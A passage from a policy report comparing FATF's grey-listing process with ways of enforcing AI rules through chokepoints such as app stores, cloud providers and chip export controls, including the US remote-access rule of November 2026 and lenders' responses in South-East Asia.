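U4 collects the arguments over going further. A UN panel on financial integrity proposed a body with universal representation, in which groups of countries would share seats. The legal scholar Matthew Stephenson has reported the counterargument that equal votes could weaken the standards, and that the content of the standards matters more than who has a seat. That objection applies mostly to writing the rules and is weaker against giving listed countries an independent appeal, which they lack. Two delegations other than the evaluated country's can have a flawed evaluation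 reopened, but this procedure does not cover listings. RUSI researchers have suggested an ombudsman. After leaving FATF, its former executive secretary David Lewis also raised concerns about constant pressure from member governments to give their own officials jobs in the secretariat.

### The 2024 criteria

In October 2024 FATF changed the filter that decides which badly rated countries it reviews first. It doubled the asset cut-off to $10 billion, but FATF members and high-income countries with more than two banks get priority whatever their assets (FATF, 2024). FATF expects the change could halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in the new round.

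FATF's announcement said that the least developed countries, a UN category, would not get priority unless FATF agreed that they posed a significant risk. The procedures reverse this default for those above the $10 billion filter, which escape active review only if delegations reach consensus that they do not pose a significant risk. If delegations disagree, such a country is therefore spared under the announcement's wording but not under the procedures'. Least developed countries that enter review get two years to improve instead of one, unless delegations agree on a shorter period. Countries below the filter stay in a pool, from which FATF can call them up at any time.

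The new filter reduces bias in who is examined, mostly by sparing poor countries, but does little about a single large gap in a rich country. Tom Keatinge of RUSI made this point in RUSI's *FATF Unveils New 'Gray List' Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024) and called for higher standards for the financial centres that handle illicit money. The results are not yet visible. FATF adopted the first two evaluations of the new round in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). A year of observation and a review must follow, so the first ordinary listing under the new criteria could hardly come before February 2027.

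### The 2026 decisions

The countries that FATF listed in 2026 had their evaluations under the old rules. Its statements give the dates, with Monaco added for comparison.

| Jurisdiction | Evaluation adopted | Listed | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monaco | December 2022 | June 2024 | 18 |
| Kuwait | June 2024 | February 2026 | 20 |
| Papua New Guinea | September 2024 | February 2026 | 17 |
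| Iraq | November 2024 | June 2026 | 19 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | December 2024 | June 2026 | 18 |

A rich Gulf state, a European microstate and a poor Pacific country all waited about a year and a half. Kuwait is the most telling case, because FATF acknowledged significant progress on the vast majority of its recommendations but still listed the country with three actions left. Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina each received nine actions. Their plans call for specific work, such as more money-laundering prosecutions and reliable records of company owners, but FATF decides how many more prosecutions are enough. Both countries had left the list in 2018, so they already knew the process.

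Vietnam is a harder test. FATF ended an earlier round of monitoring in February 2014 and listed the country again in June 2023. Le Courrier du Vietnam's *Le Vietnam adopte un plan d'action contre le blanchiment d'argent* (2026) reports that a deputy prime minister signed a national plan on 26 June 2026 to carry out Vietnam's commitments. FIN-FSA reports that in October FATF still expressed significant concern and said it would consider next steps if Vietnam made no tangible improvements by the next plenary.

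Cameroon joined the list in the same month as Vietnam. All its deadlines had expired by June 2026, yet FATF only encouraged it to finish, as it did Haiti, which has been on the list since 2021. FATF can answer that it saw continued progress in both. Its procedures define insufficient progress mainly as leaving most of the actions unfinished after their deadlines. If FATF published the number of overdue actions for every listed country at each plenary, Vietnam would know how close it was to the black list, and others could check whether FATF had a good reason to be gentler with Cameroon.

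### Do the scores explain the lists?

FATF's defenders reply that politics has little influence, because evaluation scores send countries to review. The single nomination in more than a decade and the similar timing in the table both support them. Poor countries have fewer trained investigators and weaker courts, so an honest assessor would often give them lower scores, which on this view explains why the list is lopsided.

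An invented example shows how to test the claim. Assessors evaluate 60 poorer countries and 60 richer ones, and 30 of the poorer and six of the richer cross the thresholds. FATF lists 20 of the 30 and four of the six. The list contains five poorer countries for every richer one, but FATF listed two thirds of each group that crossed the thresholds, so the imbalance came earlier, from the thresholds, the assessors' marks or the countries themselves. If FATF had listed only one of the six, its listing decisions would be suspect, unless the other five had done more to improve during their year of observation.

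Some of the data is public, including FATF's table of every country's ratings since 2014, which AMLP Forum describes. A researcher could use the table to find countries that crossed the thresholds but were never listed, then test whether membership, income or an alliance with the United States predicts which ones. This would measure bias in the step from ratings to listing, but it would not detect assessors who rate their allies leniently. Detecting that would require independent experts to grade the same evidence without knowing the country.

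The rest is in confidential papers: progress reports at the end of observation, the Joint Groups' proposals and any changes the plenary made to them, failed nominations, and the objections that blocked removals. These papers would show whether Pakistan's reviewers recommended its release in 2021 and who disagreed. FATF could publish them a few years after each decision, when they would no longer disrupt negotiations.

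## Choosing where to apply pressure on an AI service

A list of countries, even a fair one, puts pressure on an AI developer only if the developer needs something that the listing governments can withhold. FATF already had this leverage because banks everywhere needed dollar accounts in New York. The designer of an AI scheme has to choose among several layers, from chips to app stores, and a bad choice burdens honest firms and gives everyone a reason to find other suppliers.

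### Why networks grow hubs

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains why so much of the world economy passes through a few firms and places, mostly without anyone having planned it. A bank joining a payment network gains most by connecting to banks that already have many connections, so the best-connected banks keep pulling ahead. Many services also become more useful to each user as others join, and firms at the centre learn from handling everyone's business. A user who prefers a rival then gains little by switching alone, because the rival becomes useful only when many others switch too.

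European banks and American competitors of the bank now called Citibank built SWIFT in the 1970s because they did not want to depend on that bank's own messaging system. SWIFT grew from about 500 member firms in 1977 to some 11,000 in 2016, by which time the banks that built it all depended on it. The internet's designers meant traffic to route around any blockage, but about 300 undersea cables carry 97% of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handle a huge share of the data.

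### Watching and blocking

A state with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could observe every inmate. The state can also deny others access to the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

SWIFT has been pressed both to hand over data and to cut off customers. FATF asked for its records in 1992, and SWIFT refused, arguing that it was like a telephone company and should not hand over its customers' messages. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made it hard to refuse, and it complied in secret. In 2012 the EU, under American pressure, banned SWIFT from serving the Iranian banks on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them.

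Farrell and Newman argue that a state can use a hub only if it has legal or physical authority over it and the laws and agencies to exercise that authority. The United States had both in finance. It also had authority over the internet's hubs, which its National Security Agency used for surveillance on a vast scale, but it had few legal means to make technology companies cut off foreigners, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests. The companies that run today's largest clouds and app stores grew up under that policy, so authority over them does not guarantee that the government has the power or the wish to use them against a foreign developer.

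Farrell and Newman acknowledge limits to their theory. Some markets, such as oil, have too many sellers for any one of them to control. Users also stay with a hub only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and every use of a chokepoint adds to the drawbacks. Their *Foreign Affairs* article "The Weaponized World Economy" argues that by 2025 rival powers had chokepoints of their own and were using them against the United States, as it had done to others. The clearest case is China, which refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. If Washington ordered app stores to drop a Chinese AI developer, Beijing could respond by withholding magnets.

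### Five criteria

Fishman (2026) argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* that a dependency is a true chokepoint only if one country or a close coalition dominates the market, buyers can't find substitutes quickly, and the controlling country hurts its target much more than itself. Many dependencies that look like chokepoints don't meet these conditions. In Fishman's example, China supplied about three quarters of American medical mask imports in January 2020, but within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks.

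Fishman's test is meant for conflict between states. Enforcing a rule on private firms also requires someone to notice when a firm breaks it, and a way to exclude that firm without excluding other firms. Combining the test with Farrell and Newman's conditions gives five criteria for judging a layer of an AI service.

1. **Few suppliers.** A regulator can supervise a few dozen banks or two app stores, but not ten thousand web hosts.
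2. **A willing state with authority over them.** The state must have the legal power to give the suppliers orders and be prepared to use it for this purpose.
3. **No easy substitute.** If the target can replace the service in a week, losing it is a nuisance.
4. **Sight of the conduct that matters.** The supplier has to be able to tell whether its customer is following the rule.
5. **Precision.** The supplier can cut off one target without hitting others.

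### Scoring the layers

The marks below are judgements, from 0 (weak) to 2 (strong).

| Layer | Who supplies it | Few suppliers | Willing state | No substitute | Sight | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondent account | Dollars are used in nearly 90% of currency trades | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chips | Nvidia has over 85% of the AI chip market | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Data centre | Many owners in many countries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
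| Cloud account | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model host | Many firms, none dominant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Domain and login | Thousands of registrars | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Card payments | Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| App store | Apple and Google supply nearly all phone apps outside China | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

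Adding up the scores in each row would be misleading, because a high score in one column can't make up for a zero in another. A model host runs the model and can read users' prompts and the model's responses, so it has the best view of how the service is used. It is also the easiest to leave, since a developer can move the model file to another host in an afternoon.

Every AI layer has at least a partial substitute, and that is the largest difference from banking. Chips are the hardest to replace, since a new chip industry takes years to build, and Fishman treats Nvidia's position as a true chokepoint. But a developer that can't buy chips can rent them, and a modest service like the tutoring chatbot needs few. Sellers also have no routine way of knowing what buyers do with chips after they ship.

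The cloud figures are Synergy Research Group's for the third quarter of 2026, as reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). The market is less concentrated than the usual picture of three giants suggests. Amazon's share fell by three points in a year, and Oracle and Alibaba have about 4% each. Newer entrants include SpaceX with 3%, and Anthropic and CoreWeave with 2% each. However, almost all the large suppliers are American. The American firms that Haranas lists with at least 2% of the market together hold about 74%, so the US government's potential authority is more concentrated than the market itself.

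That authority depends on who owns the data centre rather than where it is, so it can still apply when a developer moves its servers abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data that an American company holds in any country. A data centre owned by a local company in a lenient country is subject only to that country's government, which is why that layer scores zero for a willing state.

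A government that dislikes this arrangement can invite in another country's cloud companies. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) maps the data centres of three American and three Chinese cloud companies as of October 2023. Countries that imported more from one of the two powers hosted more of its companies' data centres. Countries with a history of conflict with one power were much less likely to host its companies, even after allowing for the effect of conflict on trade. Lehdonvirta and colleagues read this as evidence that host countries choose whose data centres to accept, a freedom they lacked when there was only one set of hubs. A listed country could use that freedom to host its AI industry on Alibaba's or Huawei's cloud.

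Cloud companies also have more incentive than correspondent banks to exclude customers unfairly. A New York bank has little interest in taking customers from a bank in Port Moresby. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX and Anthropic all sell AI models, so they could use a rule meant for risky developers to exclude competitors.

App stores score best overall among the AI layers. Only two matter, and both review each app and can withdraw it in one country while leaving it on sale elsewhere. Their reviewers can test how a chatbot behaves but can't see how its developer trained it. Card networks are about as concentrated but see only a merchant's name, its type of business and the payment amount.

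Farrell and Newman's distinction suggests a way around some of these weaknesses. In banking, the same correspondent monitors activity and cuts off access. An AI regulator could separate these roles by requiring evidence from a model host or cloud provider, then having an app store or card network act on it. This would create a longer chain, in which each firm could blame another for a mistake.

### The developer's choice

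A developer that has moved out of a regulator's reach will still follow the rule if breaking it costs more. Roughly, it complies if

p × s × (1 − r) × V > cost of compliance,

where V is its yearly profit from the regulated market, s is the share of that profit that passes through the chokepoint, r is the part of that share it could reroute after being cut off, and p is the chance that the regulator and the intermediary actually enforce the rule.

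Suppose the tutoring company has grown and earns $20 million a year in the regulated market. App-store subscriptions bring in 60% of this, and half of those subscribers would follow the company to a website if the stores removed the app. The chance of enforcement is 50%. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × $20 million = $3 million. If complying costs $1 million a year, the company complies. If 90% of the subscribers would follow it to the website, the expected loss falls to $0.6 million and the company ignores the rule.

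Stricter enforcement would change the second result only if removal were close to certain. The expected loss passes $1 million only when the chance of enforcement is above about 83%, and it can't exceed $1.2 million. Making the detour harder, for instance by having card networks refuse subscriptions on the website too, would do more. This is why it helps to use two layers together, and why the availability of a substitute matters more than the number of suppliers. Two app stores are easy to supervise, but they put little pressure on a company whose users are willing to use a browser instead.

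The formula also helps explain why pressure through correspondent banking is so strong. A bank that loses its dollar account loses business with every country that trades in dollars, so V is far larger than its profit from the United States. Closing a cloud account can have a similar effect, because it may take the service down everywhere. If the tutoring company earned $100 million worldwide, ran everything on one cloud and could replace 90% of that capacity, a 50% chance of closure would cost it an expected $5 million. But a regulator that uses a cloud account this way also cuts off users in countries that never adopted its rule.

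Small developers respond differently because much of the cost of compliance, such as an audit or a lawyer, is fixed, while the expected loss shrinks with the firm. With $2 million in profit and the original shares, the tutoring company's expected loss would be $0.3 million, so it would ignore a rule that cost $1 million to follow. The chance of enforcement, p, may also be lower, because it depends on an intermediary that weighs its fees against the cost of checks and fines, much as a correspondent bank does.

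The formula describes a single year, and r tends to rise with time. Fishman argues that targets start adapting as soon as a restriction appears, and that bystanders adapt too. After American sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, CIPS, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. European governments are already paying for clouds outside American control, although Washington has not yet used American clouds against them. Fishman therefore advises against tightening restrictions step by step, because each step gives the target time to prepare for the next. This advice is hard to reconcile with FATF's patient approach, since the year of observation and agreed plan are a large part of why its lists are accepted.

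Governments are harder to pressure than firms. Lagarda and Verastegui put the cost of a FATF listing at about 1% of annual GDP, which would be $320 million for a country with a GDP of $32 billion. The tutoring company would lose $6 million a year if the app stores removed it and half of those subscribers followed it to the website. The stores would have to remove more than 50 such companies to match the damage from a FATF listing. This comparison is rough because it sets lost profits against lost capital inflows, but few lenient countries have an AI industry of that size. Threatening the cloud accounts of a country's hospitals and banks would immediately increase the pressure, but it would also repeat the worst feature of de-risking.

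### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the developer runs the model and users connect to it. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, they can run it without a cloud account, merchant account or app store listing, and the developer may earn nothing from them that a regulator could threaten. Nobody can recall the copies, and they keep working even if the developer loses access to all of these services, whereas a bank cut off from New York loses the use of its dollars.

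How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each leading open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a combined index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

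Other measures give longer gaps.

| Measure | Gap behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Raschka, best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Older comparison, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Older comparison, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The general average comes from the research group Epoch AI, and the cybersecurity figure comes from its researcher Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and reported a wider gap on private tests, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. All these figures may understate how far open models are behind the most advanced systems, since, as Raschka notes, laboratories may reach a score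 privately before they release anything.

A rule enforced through hosted services can delay the spread of a capability for as long as open-weight models lag behind closed ones. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking skill in January, an open-weight model may match it by July or August, which gives others half a year to repair their software. The lag is irrelevant to many other rules. A tutoring chatbot does not need the newest model, so a company that wants to avoid a rule on children's data can already use an open-weight model that is good enough.

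Large models' hardware requirements restore some of the regulator's leverage. Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at only half a byte per parameter, it needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory, more than 40 times the memory of a 32-gigabyte laptop. Families will not run it at home but will use it through a company that rents or owns large servers, and that company may need a cloud account, a merchant account and an app store listing. But the regulator then has to deal with dozens of hosts instead of one developer, and each host can change and rename the model.

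Smaller models escape even this. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on the phone itself, without a signal. The same technology could run a chatbot that breaks the rules on chatbots, and only the phone's maker or the app store could stop it. Users could also avoid the store by installing software from elsewhere.

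A government could instead put pressure on whoever publishes the weights. In the timeline of major releases in *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), all the entries for the first seven months of 2026 come from two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot. The United States has little authority over them, except through the chips they need for the next model. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban during the summer and decided against it. A ban would stop American companies from publishing or hosting the models openly, but it would not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

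### Serving users and training models

Rules on serving users govern how a developer's chatbot behaves, for example by requiring it to check ages or label its answers as machine-made. A developer that breaks such a rule does so every day, in front of users, and needs its cloud, payment and app-store accounts to continue. An app store can test the product one month and remove it the next, and the removal still stops the violation, at least through that store.

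Rules on training apply to a process that happens once, out of public view. Card networks and app stores cannot see it. Cloud providers, data centres and chip sellers might notice a customer using thousands of chips for weeks, but closing the account after training has ended does not change the model.

A regulator can still make market access conditional on a training rule. An app store could refuse any chatbot whose developer can't show an audit of how it trained the model, much as a correspondent bank asks a respondent bank for evidence of its controls. As before, whether the developer complies then depends on its profit in the regulated market. This works when a company sells its own model to the public, but not when it publishes the weights and unrelated firms serve them, or when the model is dangerous even if it is never sold.

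A listing could also come too late. In recent cases, FATF listed a country about a year and a half after evaluating it, but a training run can finish in a few months. The listing could punish a country for models its companies had already trained, copied and sold. To prevent a forbidden training run, the provider would have to check the customer before giving it access to the chips.

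## Using cloud providers and data centres

The idea that a cloud provider should check its customers before renting them chips came from banking. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require large providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks on anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading model. They saw advantages over controlling chip sales alone, because a seller can do little about a chip it has already shipped, while a cloud provider can measure each customer's use and suspend access at any time. The government would keep adjusting the threshold so that ordinary customers never faced the checks.

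Heim, Egan and six co-authors went further in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which gives providers four roles:

- as securers, they protect customers' models and the data centres themselves from theft and sabotage;
- as record keepers, they hold details of customers and their usage that the government can ask for;
- as verifiers, they check whether a customer's account of its work matches what they can measure;
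- as enforcers, they limit or end the access of customers who break the rules.

A correspondent bank already keeps records, checks what its respondent banks tell it and closes accounts. How well a cloud provider could do the same depends on how much of its customers' activity it can see.

### What a provider can see

A provider knows who pays the bill, which chips the customer rents and for how long, and how the chips are connected. Heim and his co-authors argue that this is enough to estimate how much computation a job has used, and usually to tell whether the job is training a model or serving users. One of them, Tim Fist, made the same point in Welch's *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (2024), writing that a customer with 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips on a fast network is probably not using them to host a blog. If those chips run for 30 days at 35% of their peak speed, they perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵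 operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so a regulator could learn from usage records alone that a developer had probably exceeded that threshold.

A cloud provider's usage records do not show what a model is for or how it behaves. The same month of computing could produce a tutoring model or a tool for breaking into hospital computer systems. Banks have an easier task because money laundering consists of payments, which they handle. To find out whether a chatbot is safe, a cloud provider would have to test it, which is not part of renting out chips.

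Identity checks can fail too. Fist warned that anyone who can afford to train a leading model can also afford false documents and shell companies. A developer could also split its work between providers, none of which would see the total. Honest customers would resist closer inspection. Fist asked whether a French AI laboratory would want an American cloud company, often its direct competitor, to know what kinds of model it was building. Trusted execution environments, hardware that hides data even from the machine's owner, might help. Researchers have proposed using them to confirm facts about a job, such as its size, without revealing the code or the data.

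### The American proposal of 2024

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines. American cloud providers would have had to:

1. verify the identity of their foreign customers and keep records;
2. make their foreign resellers do the same;
3. tell Commerce within 15 days when they learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

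Commerce could also have ordered providers to restrict a foreign customer with a pattern of using American clouds for malicious cyber activity, or every customer in a country where many people were doing so. Providers would have had 180 days to comply, and the restriction would have lapsed after a year unless Commerce extended it. This was close to a section 311 power for the cloud. Fist thought Commerce was right to be cautious about restricting a whole country, because customers could often move to a foreign provider, and the United States would then lose its ability to monitor them and its leverage.

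Commerce took comments until April 2024 but had issued no final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports. The identity checks were based on an earlier order, which Trump had signed in January 2021 and left in place.

Congress tried a different approach with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control foreigners' use of American chips over a network as it controls shipments. The House passed the bill in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by a wide margin in January 2026. Meanwhile, Commerce had begun to require customer checks for certain chip licences. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), applicants must show that the recipient will screen out unauthorised remote users, and must list remote users headquartered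 in China, Russia and six other places.

### The rule of November 2026

The closest parallel to correspondent banking so far is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented, and comments are accepted until 19 January 2027. The Bureau is part of the Commerce Department and runs US export controls. Lawyers call it BIS, but it is unrelated to the Bank for International Settlements. Following an executive order, the Bureau now writes "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". The new term covers the same chips and models, and does not mean systems that outperform people.

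Chinese companies already needed a licence to acquire advanced American chips anywhere in the world, as *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains, but they could still rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Chinese firms therefore rented capacity in data centres in South-East Asia.

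The rule leaves part of that old advice in place and restricts the rental of computing power by controlling the chips. American export law covers many chips made abroad with American technology, and it treats a change in a chip's use or user as a transfer that may need a licence. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will be used in a data centre, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Haiti and Somalia.

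"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power used in US export rules. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives its TPP of 15,824. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

A hypothetical data centre in Malaysia has 4,000 H100s and rents 600 of them to a Chinese games company. That comes to about 9.5 million TPP, which is below the licensing threshold. A Singapore company then asks to rent 200 more. If its parent is in Beijing, the total rises to about 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence. The operator can't learn this from the Singapore company's registration, which is why the rule requires careful checks of direct and indirect ownership. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues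 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to linked data centres together, so moving the second customer to a sister site may not help.

For a rule about advanced models, 12 million TPP is low. The 2023 executive order asked developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and 760 H100s, roughly enough to reach the TPP threshold, would need about 12 years to perform that many. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026) says in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that the threshold covers almost any AI data centre. A low threshold makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting chips among data centres. A customer that wanted 20,000 H100s would need at least 27 unlinked data centres to stay below it, and training one model across them would be slow. The low threshold also covers running models, which takes far fewer chips than training the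 largest ones.

Data centres that already supplied such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face future export restrictions. The Bureau reviews applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop or videos on a social network, are exempt on the grounds that they pose less of a threat. Operators will find this exemption hard to apply because it depends on the customer's purpose. A company can train a recommender and a language model on the same chips, so the operator may have to rely on the customer's word.

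### Five designated countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. The Bureau says these countries have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone else. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

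Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, allegedly passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it is cooperating with American inspections.

Commerce also threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. It may restrict their exports to the United States, tighten their chip licences or lower their status in the export-control system, and it may blacklist the people and firms involved. The threat to exports could persuade even a government with a small AI industry to act against evasion, since countries such as Malaysia and Thailand sell the United States far more than computing power.

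Washington had earlier planned something broader. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have sorted all countries into tiers. Eighteen allies would have had nearly free access to chips, embargoed countries almost none, and most other countries a cap of about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. Companies that met security and reporting standards could have exceeded the caps by becoming "validated end users". Firms from allied countries could have obtained this status for sites around the world, and other firms for sites in one country (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. tightens controls on advanced computing chips and global AI diffusion*, 2025). The rule would also have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

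Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November rule formally rescinded it. The Diffusion Rule was complex, but it let a company in an ordinary country gain access to more chips by improving its own conduct, and the company knew in advance what was expected. Both features would be useful in an AI safety scheme.

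### Compared with correspondent banking

| Link | Correspondent banking | The November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | FATF's members agree on 40 Recommendations | The US Treasury and National Security Council wrote a regulation |
| Assessment of countries | Officials from other countries publish an evaluation | The US government judges the risk of diversion |
| Warning before listing | Usually a year or more | Three days from release to effect |
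| Legal force | Each country passes its own law | American law applies directly to the chips |
| Who checks | The correspondent bank | The chip supplier and the data centre operator |
| What they check | The respondent bank's controls | The customer's headquarters, ownership and volume of use |
| Leverage | The correspondent can close the account | The operator needs licences for future chips |
| Getting off the list | The country completes an agreed action plan | The US government decides, with no agreed plan |

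According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, told Stan that, as far as they knew, this had never happened with a Bureau rule before. The Treasury also names foreign banks under section 311, so it has long experience of using private firms to exclude foreign ones.

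Checks go deeper than they do in banking, where a correspondent need not investigate its respondent's customers. The November rule covers both direct and indirect access to computing power. If a data centre operator leases space to a smaller cloud company that rents out its chips, the operator has to ask who is renting them.

Leverage is weaker in the short run because installed chips keep working. To compensate, the rule treats taking on a new Chinese customer as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator had nothing to do with the original export. An operator that ignores this risks penalties under American law and may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. That threat matters much less to a company that expects to be caught eventually and wants a few profitable years first than to one that plans to keep growing.

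The rule does poorly on the tests of fairness that apply to FATF. One government made the decision without giving the five countries a vote, and it has published no list of tasks that would end their designation. Operators could not have foreseen all of the rule either. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese firms contestable, and operators had reason to rely on the advice of 2009 and 2014. The rule also treats companies unequally, because it exempts those with an American parent even though they could divert chips too. Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained that American agencies gave it little help in its investigations, particularly in a case involving Super Micro, an American server supplier, according to *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026).

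### How the five countries responded

None of the South-East Asian governments refused to cooperate. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies that used their links to the country to break other countries' laws. It opened talks with Washington, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, said she wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told CNBC that the country did not want to be a transit point for chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and asking industry about its effects. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary at the FBI's request and found unused server racks with no chips in them. Brazil, the only designated country outside the region, has received little attention in the debate.

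Malaysia had the most to lose, having attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*, 2026). On 24 November the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Malaysia's trade ministry had the national investment agency tell data centres not to host or serve any of the seven.

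This quick response to a foreign list looks like what FATF hopes a listing will produce. But Malaysia had required a permit for re-exporting American AI chips since July 2025, and Washington designated it anyway, much as FATF listed Monaco after it had passed nine new laws. It is too early to know whether any of the five will now change its laws.

Industry has mostly asked for time. The Asia-Pacific head of Digital Realty, an American data-centre company, stressed that the rule was still interim. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity already contracted in South-East Asia might never be built. That estimate comes from one anonymous source, but the region's exposure is large. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026) puts the share of the region's capacity with links to China at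 32 to 63%, a range wide enough to suggest that little is known about who uses these chips.

### Banks begin to check as well

The rule puts its duties on chip suppliers and data centres, but their lenders reacted fastest. American export law forbids knowingly financing a transaction that breaks the rules, and a data centre that can't get chips can't repay its loan. Singapore's central bank also told financial institutions to be vigilant. By 25 November, Citi, Standard Chartered and Singapore's three largest banks were asking data-centre clients to say who ultimately used their chips and to prove compliance, according to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*AI芯片管制收紧 银行严审数据中心最终用户*, 2026). Citi and JPMorgan had already added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge Data Centres, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital (Dina, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*,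 2026).

The following cases come from the same site's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) and from 方 (2026), in *美晶片禁令衝擊亞洲數據中心 花旗與大華銀行嚴審放貸*.

| Borrower | Loan | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Delayed their review |
| Zankore Hypercloud, an Indonesian cloud company | $3.1 billion | Four banks questioned whether it could legally buy its chips |
| Aolani, a Singapore cloud company | $480 million | Asked extra questions |
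| Digital Halo | $372 million | One bank dropped out |
| A data centre in Thailand | $300 million | A private credit fund withdrew |

The loans come to about $7.8 billion, excluding Zankore, whose case became public later. Faisal's *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (2026) gives the same total and adds that nobody had reported a cancelled deal. By comparison, lenders have provided more than $49 billion to data-centre companies in the Asia-Pacific region since 2023, according to El Financiero's *¿Se 'enfría' el negocio de la IA?* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (2026) reports that lenders increasingly want to see an American licence before a borrower can draw money for chips. The delays had not ended by 7 December, when AsiaOne's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026) reported that lenders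 were still weighing whether some borrowers would get licences.

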